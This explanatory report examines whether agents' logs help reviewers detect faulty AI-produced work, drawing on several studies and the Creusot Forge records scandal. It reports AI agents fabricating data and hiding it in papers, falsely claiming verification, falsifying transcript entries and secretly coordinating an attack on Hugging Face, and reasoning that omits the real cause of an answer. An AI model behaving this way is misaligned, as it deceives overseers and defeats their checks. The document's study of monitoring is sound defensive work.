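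To check whether the systems looked at the test answers, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those answers. With 30% reversed, a program that has learned the rule perfectly agrees with only about 70% of the answers, so a much higher score is a warning sign. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had not looked at the answers, but in those four runs and one more it had used only part of the data or made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too. A drainage agent that sized pipes from made-up rainfall could likewise produce drawings that looked normal.

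Both systems also try several versions of an experiment and choose which one to take further. They should choose by the training and tuning scores, because picking the best of several test scores makes a method look better than it is. If five programs guess at random on 100 accept-or-reject items, the best one will get about 56 right on average. Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, with the versions ranked in the same order on every score. They reversed the test scores so that the version with the worst training score had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that version with the original scores, but picked it 49% of the time with the reversed ones. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

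Other choices were careless rather than self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 data sets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy data sets when it could see the best earlier scores on each, and spread its choices evenly when it could not. The order of two accuracy measures in the instructions also affected which ones the systems reported, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose the more flattering measure.

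### An AI reviewer with and without the record

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The faults were choosing benchmarks poorly, letting test data into training (data leakage), misusing a metric, and selecting results by test score. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in training and altered the logs to match.

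The reviewer was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition, it received the task description, the paper and rules for spotting one named fault, and answered yes or no to whether the fault was present. In the other condition, it also received the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, full record | Faults detected, paper alone | Faults detected, full record | Sound cases flagged, paper alone | Sound cases flagged, full record |
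|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the papers, the reviewer's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. On data leakage, it flagged sound papers more often than faulty ones. Seeing the full record improved its accuracy for every type of fault. For selection by test score, however, the reviewer found more faults but did not raise fewer false alarms.

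The improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. If the cases were independent, even the smallest improvement, 15 percentage points for the choice of benchmark, would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Luo and colleagues report a far smaller probability for all four faults, but that figure is hard to reproduce from their table.

### The same reviewer on 1,000 papers

Half the cases in the experiment had the fault, which is probably a much higher share than a journal would see. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-written papers, of which 100 have one of these faults, and the overall rates apply.

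| | Paper alone | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers caught | 47 | 78 |
| Faulty papers missed | 53 | 22 |
| Sound papers wrongly flagged | 399 | 270 |
| Share of flagged papers that are faulty | about 11% | about 22% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are faulty | about 10% | about 3% |

When the reviewer sees only the paper, flagged and unflagged papers are faulty about equally often, so the journal could do as well by choosing papers to investigate at random. When the reviewer sees the full record, an unflagged paper is about 29 times as likely to be sound as faulty, up from nine times before the review. The review therefore multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by about 3.2, which is much closer to the figure for the weaker drainage inspection than to the figure for the stronger one.

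The journal would still have 348 flagged papers to sort out, and more than three-quarters of them would be sound. If only ten of the 1,000 papers were faulty, the reviewer would catch about eight and wrongly flag 297. False flags also increase with the number of faults the journal looks for. If the reviewer ran all four checks on every paper and its mistakes were independent, about 77% of the papers with none of the faults would get at least one false flag. A journal could use these flags to decide which logs a person should read first, but not to reject papers.

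### What the experiment leaves open

The study's design may partly explain the poor result from papers alone. Luo and colleagues describe inserting data leakage by changing the code and logs, but they don't mention changing the paper. If they left the paper as it was, it contained no trace of the fault, and reviewers could only guess. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly argues that AI reviewers that read only the text could not notice if an AI scientist had fabricated its results. When a paper's own authors introduce a fault, the paper may contain clues, such as an implausibly high score. The AI Scientist's 100% scores were such a clue to anyone who knew about the reversed answers.

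The full record also had advantages it may lack in practice. The researchers made the logs match the inserted fault and told the reviewer which fault to look for. An engineer reading a drainage agent's log would not know whether to look for a skipped calculation, a wrong storm or a stolen password, and the agent might not have logged any of them.

The main results also don't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. This matters because a vendor might be willing to hand over calculation files but not the agent's logs. Luo and colleagues say that logs help reviewers find problems with the choice of benchmark or metric and with selection by test score, and that code adds most when the fault is in the implementation.

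Both systems date from 2025, and the reviewer was a fast, inexpensive model from the same year. A newer reviewer might make better use of the record or the paper. Some of the flags counted as false alarms might also have been justified. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes automated audits of scientific code and a close reading of 20 flags on code that had passed scientists' tests. Some flags pointed to real differences between the code and its written description, while others came from contradictions in the instructions. The audit did not establish how many of the 20 were defects.

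### Each fault beside its clean twin

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests the same idea with tighter controls. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. Another program then inserts a single fault, such as refunding the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. It replays the case with that fault, so every faulty case has a matching correct one.

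For four of the six types of fault, the customer receives an identical reply whether or not the fault occurred. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean cases just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean cases.

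The model raised no false alarms in 100 clean cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's cases were faulty, only 55% of the model's flags would be right.

Some of the improvement came from the instruction to check each step. When the model saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean cases fell from 100 percentage points to 69. A smaller model with the full record and the same instruction flagged every clean case, so a flag from it was no evidence of a fault. Even the better model was bad at noticing false promises in the reply. It always flagged one of the four promises that Mohammadi invented, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. Someone still has to read the output carefully, even after checking every step.

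The script had only six steps, and the two models were small enough to run on a single workstation. The test shows that a record can reveal faults that the output cannot, but it provides little evidence about whether reviewers would find them in several days of work.

### When people read the record

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a study in which people reviewed an agent's work on office tasks. In one task, a CV gave a fictional location, and the agent treated it as a real place in Europe. People who looked only at the output found the error in one of ten cases. Those who also looked at a diagram of the agent's workflow found it in four of eight. People who compared sources, for example by setting the instructions beside the output or rerunning a step, found it in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so those who checked more may have been more careful to begin with.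 Still, the results suggest that reviewers are more likely to find faults when they use a record to test the work than when they only read it.

Reading the record can also falsely reassure people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web and shows its steps. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the browser showed only two. In another task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the participants and the agent together were wrong in ten of 12 attempts, so access to the steps was not a sufficient safeguard.

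In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with this display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Studies of 12 people are too small to detect a slight gain in accuracy. Everyone also had some record to read, so the results don't show how people would have done without one.

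A good result can mislead models in the opposite direction. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a research agent gave the right title of an essay but falsely claimed to have independently verified every detail. Many of the models that reviewed the steps reported no errors, apparently because the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 did find the unsupported claim.

In scientific review, the evidence that records help reviewers is encouraging, but most of it lacks a comparison group. The reviewers in *FARS* (2026), a study of a system that writes research papers automatically, compared each paper's claims with its code, logs and raw results. They found numbers that they could not trace to any result and descriptions that didn't match the code. They also found references to papers that don't exist, but they could have found those from the text alone, as happened with Deloitte's report. *On the limits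 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected 45 scientists' opinions of human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for finding problems in the code, including one problem that a scientist thought nobody could have found from the manuscript. These are individual comments, so they don't show how many problems the reviewers missed.

More material also gives auditors more ways to make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that one project's organizers withdrew their claim that a paper was wrong after discovering they had compared running times in different units. In another project, AI agents sometimes copied the numbers from the paper when missing files prevented them from rerunning an analysis. An engineer who asks an AI tool to recalculate pipe sizes should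 therefore withhold the finished drawings until it has answered.

The records of recent models still contain much that their outputs don't show. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) gave the same scientific tasks to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model judged that all three succeeded between 84% and 89% of the time, but Claude made about 30 times as many errors along the way as GPT-5.4. An agent may correct an error before it finishes, so Claude's finished work was not necessarily worse. But a certifier who saw only the success rates would have missed the difference in errors.

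### Searching thousands of logs

Firms with thousands of agent runs have to let software do much of the reading. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and others, explains how. The analyst chooses a question, organizes the logs, reads some by hand and works out which signs software can look for to answer the question. The analyst then builds a scanner, a program or language model that looks for those signs, and tests it before drawing statistical conclusions.

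In the guide's example, AI agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. The analysts read some logs and noticed that agents sometimes refused to carry out a step. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because the models phrased them in many different ways. They then had a language model read each log in full and sort it into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. A search for "skipped" in a drainage agent's log would probably fail for the same reason.

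According to Dubois and colleagues, language models used as scanners sometimes start doing the task in the log instead of judging it, report things that aren't there, or lose track of material in the middle of a long log. Splitting the log into shorter pieces and making the scanner cite the lines it relies on can help. Analysts should also compare the scanner's verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them.

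The comparison must include logs that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise nobody will learn what the scanner misses. In the example of 1,000 papers, the reviewer with the full record left 652 unflagged, of which 22 were faulty. A person who carefully read 50 of the 652, chosen at random, would have a better than 80% chance of finding at least one fault.

Finding where the work went wrong is harder than deciding whether it did. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs by programming agents, in which experts had marked the steps responsible. They first gave models the raw logs, and the models scored between 16% and 19% on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the marked steps and flags few others.

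Li and colleagues built a tool that converts each log into a standard list of steps and arranges it as a tree. Steps that only look at files stay on the same branch, while each step that changes something starts a new one. The tool raised the scores to between 46% and 48%. GPT-5, the best of the three models, found about 51% of the marked steps, and 45% of the steps it flagged were correct. The experts also sometimes disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.73 out of 1. How a firm organizes its records can therefore matter a great deal, but an engineer who relied on this tool would still miss about half of the faulty steps. The models in these tests also had the information that the run had failed, which a certifier usually lacks.

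Reviewers can also use a log to find which party in a delegation chain made a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in the final reports of three AI research systems. In one system, the orchestrator introduced every error. In another, the orchestrator introduced 53%, and sub-agents passed the rest up to it. An engineer who checked only the sub-agents' work would miss every error in the first system and about half in the second.

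### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the largest published attempt to learn from agents' records. Over six days at OpenAI, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked out what had happened.

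The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so the researchers had other AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. With this help, they established the order of events, how the agents had divided the work, and the agents' probable reason for attacking Hugging Face, none of which the agents' evaluation scores could have shown.

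The AI readers were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The AI readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read so much in the time available.

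The researchers estimated that their record covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, after picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. Agents had also falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. METR is less sure of its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. The engineer with a drainage log has an easier job than METR had, but must seal the plans before anyone knows whether there is something to investigate.

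### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could combine the best features of these studies in one experiment with experienced drainage engineers. They would prepare two versions of each of 200 jobs by current AI agents, one with a single serious fault and one without it. Some faults would be the agents' own, which specialists would correct to make the clean version, and the researchers would insert the rest. They should report results for the two groups separately, because specialists who found the agents' own faults by reading logs will have missed any that left no trace there.

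For each version of a job, one engineer would see only the drawings, another the drawings and calculation files, another the drawings and logs, and another everything. The researchers would assign the engineers at random, and no engineer would see both versions of a job. The engineers would not know how many jobs were faulty or what to look for. With two versions of 200 jobs and four levels of access, the experiment would need 1,600 reviews, which would take 6,400 hours at four hours each. That is less than half the time needed for the survey of 400 sealed designs. The experiment could usually detect an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share of faults found. The researchers could also repeat the reviews with several AI models at much lower cost.

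All the engineers should have the same four hours. Those without logs can spend the time recalculating pipes, which may be a better way to find undersized ones than reading how the agent chose them. If the engineers with only the drawings found as many undersized pipes as those with the record, and raised no more false alarms, a client who cared only about the product would have little reason to pay for the record.

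The result could differ for a skipped calculation that did no harm, or for a stolen password, because engineers with only the drawings would have to guess whether either had happened. If engineers who also had the logs flagged both versions equally often, the logs would not help an engineer who has to vouch for the process or the agent's conduct.

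## Whether records of AI work can be believed

In most of the experiments on reviewers, the record was accurate because the researchers had made it so. Luo and colleagues, for example, altered the logs to match each data leak they inserted. An engineer who gets a drainage agent's log from a vendor has no assurance that it is accurate. The log may contain false entries or omit some of what the agent did, and the vendor may hand over only part of it.

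### What the software records and what the agent writes

Part of an agent's log comes from the software around the model, which passes the model's requests to other programs. That software can record each command, when it ran, what it returned, and every file change. The model writes the rest, including its plans, reasons and summaries. Suppose the calculation sub-agent writes in its summary that it calculated the flow in all 40 branches separately, but the software recorded only 32 calls to the flow calculator. The engineer should trust the count of calls, because a model can write that it did a calculation without having done it.

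This advantage disappears if the agent can falsify entries, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Software can also accurately record a worthless result. If an agent writes a test that passes for any pipe size, the log will correctly show a pass even when the size is wrong.

Agents' own reports of their work can also be false, like the consent form and many of the closing summaries in BABA-Bench, so an engineer shouldn't accept "all calculations checked" without looking for the checks. These results don't show how often agents invent a particular action, since a summary can be wrong about the outcome without inventing a step.

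### What written reasoning leaves out

An agent's written reasoning may not give the real reason it chose a 450 mm pipe. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

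In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases where it had changed their answer. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that invited them to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Three methods of judging whether a model had acknowledged the hint, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

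These rates come from exam questions with planted hints, which differ greatly from drainage design, so they can't show how often an engineering agent hides its real reasons. But an agent could similarly choose 450 mm to fit the budget and then justify it with an assumption about the soil. The engineer would check the soil and never learn that the agent had based its choice on cost.

*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests two ways an unmentioned hint might affect a model's reasoning. The hint might produce reasoning so illogical that the same model would reject it without the hint, and a careful reviewer could notice such flaws. Or it might add a slight bias that builds up over many steps, each of which looks reasonable.

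*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint, because any explanation omits something and the steps it does contain may still be ones the model used. Conversely, a model may mention a hint only when comparing it with an answer it has already reached. The paper's argument is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but the engineer still doesn't learn what influenced the design.

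In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Correct arithmetic in a wrong plan

Errors in a model's reasoning can be hard to find by checking its steps, even when the reasoning is fully disclosed. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, had a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, solve 1,319 school mathematics problems. Software checked every equation in the model's working. The model got 72% of the problems wrong, and in 67.1% of those failures the software found no false equation.

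In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model wrote that 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but there is no reason to multiply the number of eggs laid by the number Janet eats.

Hegde also built a detector that looked for other signs of error, such as numbers in the problem that the working never used. It flagged 12% of the answers in which the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan, but 18.3% of the correct answers. For this kind of mistake, a flag was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct.

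Hegde calls the model weak by current standards, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for current agents. But the reason for the result applies more widely. Checking the equations can confirm the arithmetic and still miss a mistake in the choice of what to calculate. If the drainage agent starts with a ten-year storm instead of a hundred-year one, every later equation can be correct. To catch the mistake, the engineer has to compare the storm with the client's brief, which is outside the agent's reasoning.

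### The Creusot manufacturing files

People also produce false records, and some go undetected for decades. Creusot Forge, a French plant owned by the reactor builder Areva NP, made large steel parts for nuclear power stations. Each part came with a file of manufacturing details and test results. EDF, which runs France's reactors, and ASN, the nuclear safety regulator, relied on those files.

In 2016, Areva and ASN told OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, what had gone wrong. OPECST's *Compte rendu* (2016), the record of the hearing, includes two cases in which the forge's actual figures differed from those in the file ASN received. Both concern steam generators, the large heat exchangers that turn water into steam.

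| Part for | What was measured | Actual figures | File sent to ASN | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines 5 | Energy absorbed in impact tests | 42, 42 and 165 joules | 98, 120 and 165 joules | At least 60 joules |
| Flamanville 3 | Share of the steel ingot cut off | 10% | 23% | 22% |

Forges cut off part of an ingot because impurities collect there. The Gravelines file listed two failed tests as passes and left the third result unchanged.

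A hash chain makes later changes to a record detectable, but it would not have exposed either file if the forge had entered the false figures from the start, because the codes would still have matched in 2016. The chain could have helped only if the testing machine had entered 42 joules before anyone could replace the figure. A hash chain also can't show that somebody left out a test. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) describes omissions as well as altered figures, and says the forge had not sent some information on forging, heat treatment and tests to its customer or to ASN.

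Tests on the steel helped raise the alarm. Areva found weak spots in steel for the new reactor at Flamanville, in an area that earlier rules had not required it to test. EDF's laboratory also got worrying results when it tested Creusot parts. An independent audit in 2015 did not settle the matter, so Areva extended it to the manufacturing files. In early 2016, the auditors found files with conflicting documents about the same test on the same part.

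Some of these files had a double line in the margin, which marked problems that the forge had not disclosed. Areva searched more than 9,000 files for the marks and found 430, of which 283 concerned nuclear parts. In July, it sampled unmarked files and found similar problems, so it had to review about 6,000 nuclear files in full. The Gravelines file was unmarked. EDF discovered the false figures when it reread all the files for that steam generator before installing it.

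ASN's president told the hearing that Areva's checks, EDF's checks on Areva and ASN's own checks had all missed what looked like falsification. He doubted that the same checks would catch it in future. ASN said the practices had continued for several decades, and some of what happened may never be established. De Clercq reported that the inspection company Apave could not reach an overall conclusion about work before 2010.

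The forge had cut off too little of the ingot when making a part for a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor. ASN had certified the steam generator in 2012 after carrying out inspections and reviewing documents and the results of a high-pressure test. It later said that it would have refused the certificate if it had known how the forge made the part. In July 2016 it suspended the certificate, which kept the reactor shut.

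Nobody could cut a sample from the steam generator without damaging it, so Framatome (formerly Areva NP) made two copies of the part from the same grade of steel, with the same ingot weight and dimensions. It tested their chemistry, strength and impact resistance, and an independent organization monitored the mechanical tests. In March 2018, ASN concluded that the original part was fit for service and lifted the suspension, 21 months after EDF had shut down the reactor.

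Most of the other news was also reassuring. World Nuclear News' *Review of Le Creusot records passes milestone* reports that Framatome analysed 1,925 records and found no problem that called a part's fitness into question. By the end of 2018, ASN had found nothing in the operating reactors that needed repair or immediate replacement, though it had asked for further inspections and tests.

At Fessenheim, the product claim proved true even though the process claim was false. The false record was still harmful, because ASN could not tell from the file that the part was sound, and finding out by other means took nearly two years. The Gravelines results were below the required minimum, and the Fessenheim tests can't show that a different part is sound.

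The auditors were also lucky that the forge had kept accurate documents beside the false ones. An AI agent might discard an unwelcome result and leave nothing for an auditor to find. For this reason, Yin and colleagues want research agents to log rejected results and failed replications in a record that allows additions but no deletions.

### Records that the engineer cannot open or read

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives some idea of what customers might lose when a provider withholds or summarizes a model's reasoning. Young took 10,506 cases in which one of the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

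| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answers would have missed more than half of the mentions of a hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than any other model in Young's other study, but in this one it mentioned them only in its reasoning 92.5% of the time. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint.

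Searching for words is a rough method because "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a match. A provider's summary might also include details that the final answer omits. But in the 11.8% of cases with no match in either text, access to the full reasoning would probably not have revealed the hint.

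Confidentiality becomes a bigger obstacle as a chain of suppliers gets longer. The rainfall company may refuse to show its method to the engineering firm, which could copy it or take it to a competitor. If there are four suppliers in a chain below the engineering firm and each shows its log only to its direct customer, the firm can read only one of the four logs.

A complete, open record may still be too long to use. ASN expected the Creusot review to take another year or two of reading the files almost page by page. Claim links like those that Yin and colleagues propose could save an engineer days of reading if the links are right. Areva's search for double lines was a similar shortcut, which quickly found the marked files but missed all the others.

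### Records that somebody else keeps

One way to address these problems is to get the record from someone other than the party whose work it describes. ASN's *Falsification of materials analysis reports* (2016) describes a separate French case from that year, in which a metallurgy laboratory discovered that someone had altered inspection reports it had produced for a manufacturer of mechanical parts. The laboratory told the regulator. The manufacturer's customers could have found the changes sooner by asking the laboratory for its own copies.

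The drainage firm could similarly route the agent's calculations, downloads and emails through software that the firm controls, and keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Trusted hardware could show that the logging program was running, but the firm would still need outside records, such as the county's list of logins, for anything the agent did without going through that software.

Independent records are harder to fake if the party under inspection doesn't know which ones the inspector will consult. After the Creusot discoveries, EDF began making unannounced inspections and cross-inspections to counter fraud. A drainage firm could ask a rainfall archive for its download records without telling the agent's vendor beforehand.

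### Rerunning ten steps

The engineer can also repeat part of the work. Suppose the log contains 200 steps, 20 of them bad, and the engineer reruns ten chosen at random. The chance that the first is sound is 180/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 179/199, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.34, so the engineer has about a 66% chance of picking at least one bad step.

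Suppose also that the engineer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that every step is sound, and that if not, 20 steps are bad. If all ten reruns match the log, the odds rise to about 26 to 1. For a 95% chance of finding a bad step, the engineer would have to rerun 27 steps. But if only one step is bad, ten reruns have a 5% chance of including it. Choosing the design storm is a single step, and a mistake there can ruin the whole network, so the engineer should always check it and use the random sample for the other steps.

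These figures assume that rerunning a bad step always exposes it. If a rerun exposes a bad step only 80% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 66% to about 57%. Reruns can also cause false alarms, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. If 2% of sound steps fail to match on a rerun, ten sound steps will produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. The method therefore suits fixed calculations better than judgments. The log also has to contain each step's exact inputs and software version, and the engineer should choose the sample only after receiving the log.

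Repeating a wrong calculation exactly may give the same wrong result, so it can help to change an input. Hegde changed the price in the egg problem from $2 to $5. The model's written method predicts $205, but the model answered $450, so the method was a poor guide to what the model would do. Hegde ran such tests on 847 problems. The model's original answer was correct in 60.6% of the cases where the prediction and new answer agreed, compared with 31.6% overall. But 45.5% of the correct answers also failed the test, so a failure is a reason to check the answer more closely.

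The engineer could ask the drainage agent to size the same pipe for a much smaller storm. If the log describes a flow calculation but the agent returns 450 mm again, it may have copied the diameter from the neighbouring estate. The diameter might also stay the same for a good reason, such as a minimum pipe size in the local rules.

### Comparing the record with the drawings

A random sample of logged steps can't include a step that the agent never logged. To find missing work, the engineer has to start with the drawings, list all 40 branches and look for a calculation for each. Starting with the log reveals different problems, such as the agent calculating one pipe several times and using only the smallest result in the plan.

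The comparison is more useful when some of the evidence comes from outside both documents. An agent that invents a calculation can easily make it agree with its own drawing, but it can't change the readings in a public rainfall archive or the width of an existing culvert. The engineer could measure the culvert on site, much as EDF tested the Creusot steel, and compare the result with both the plan and the survey data in the log. A mismatch would be a good reason to ask for the rest of the files.
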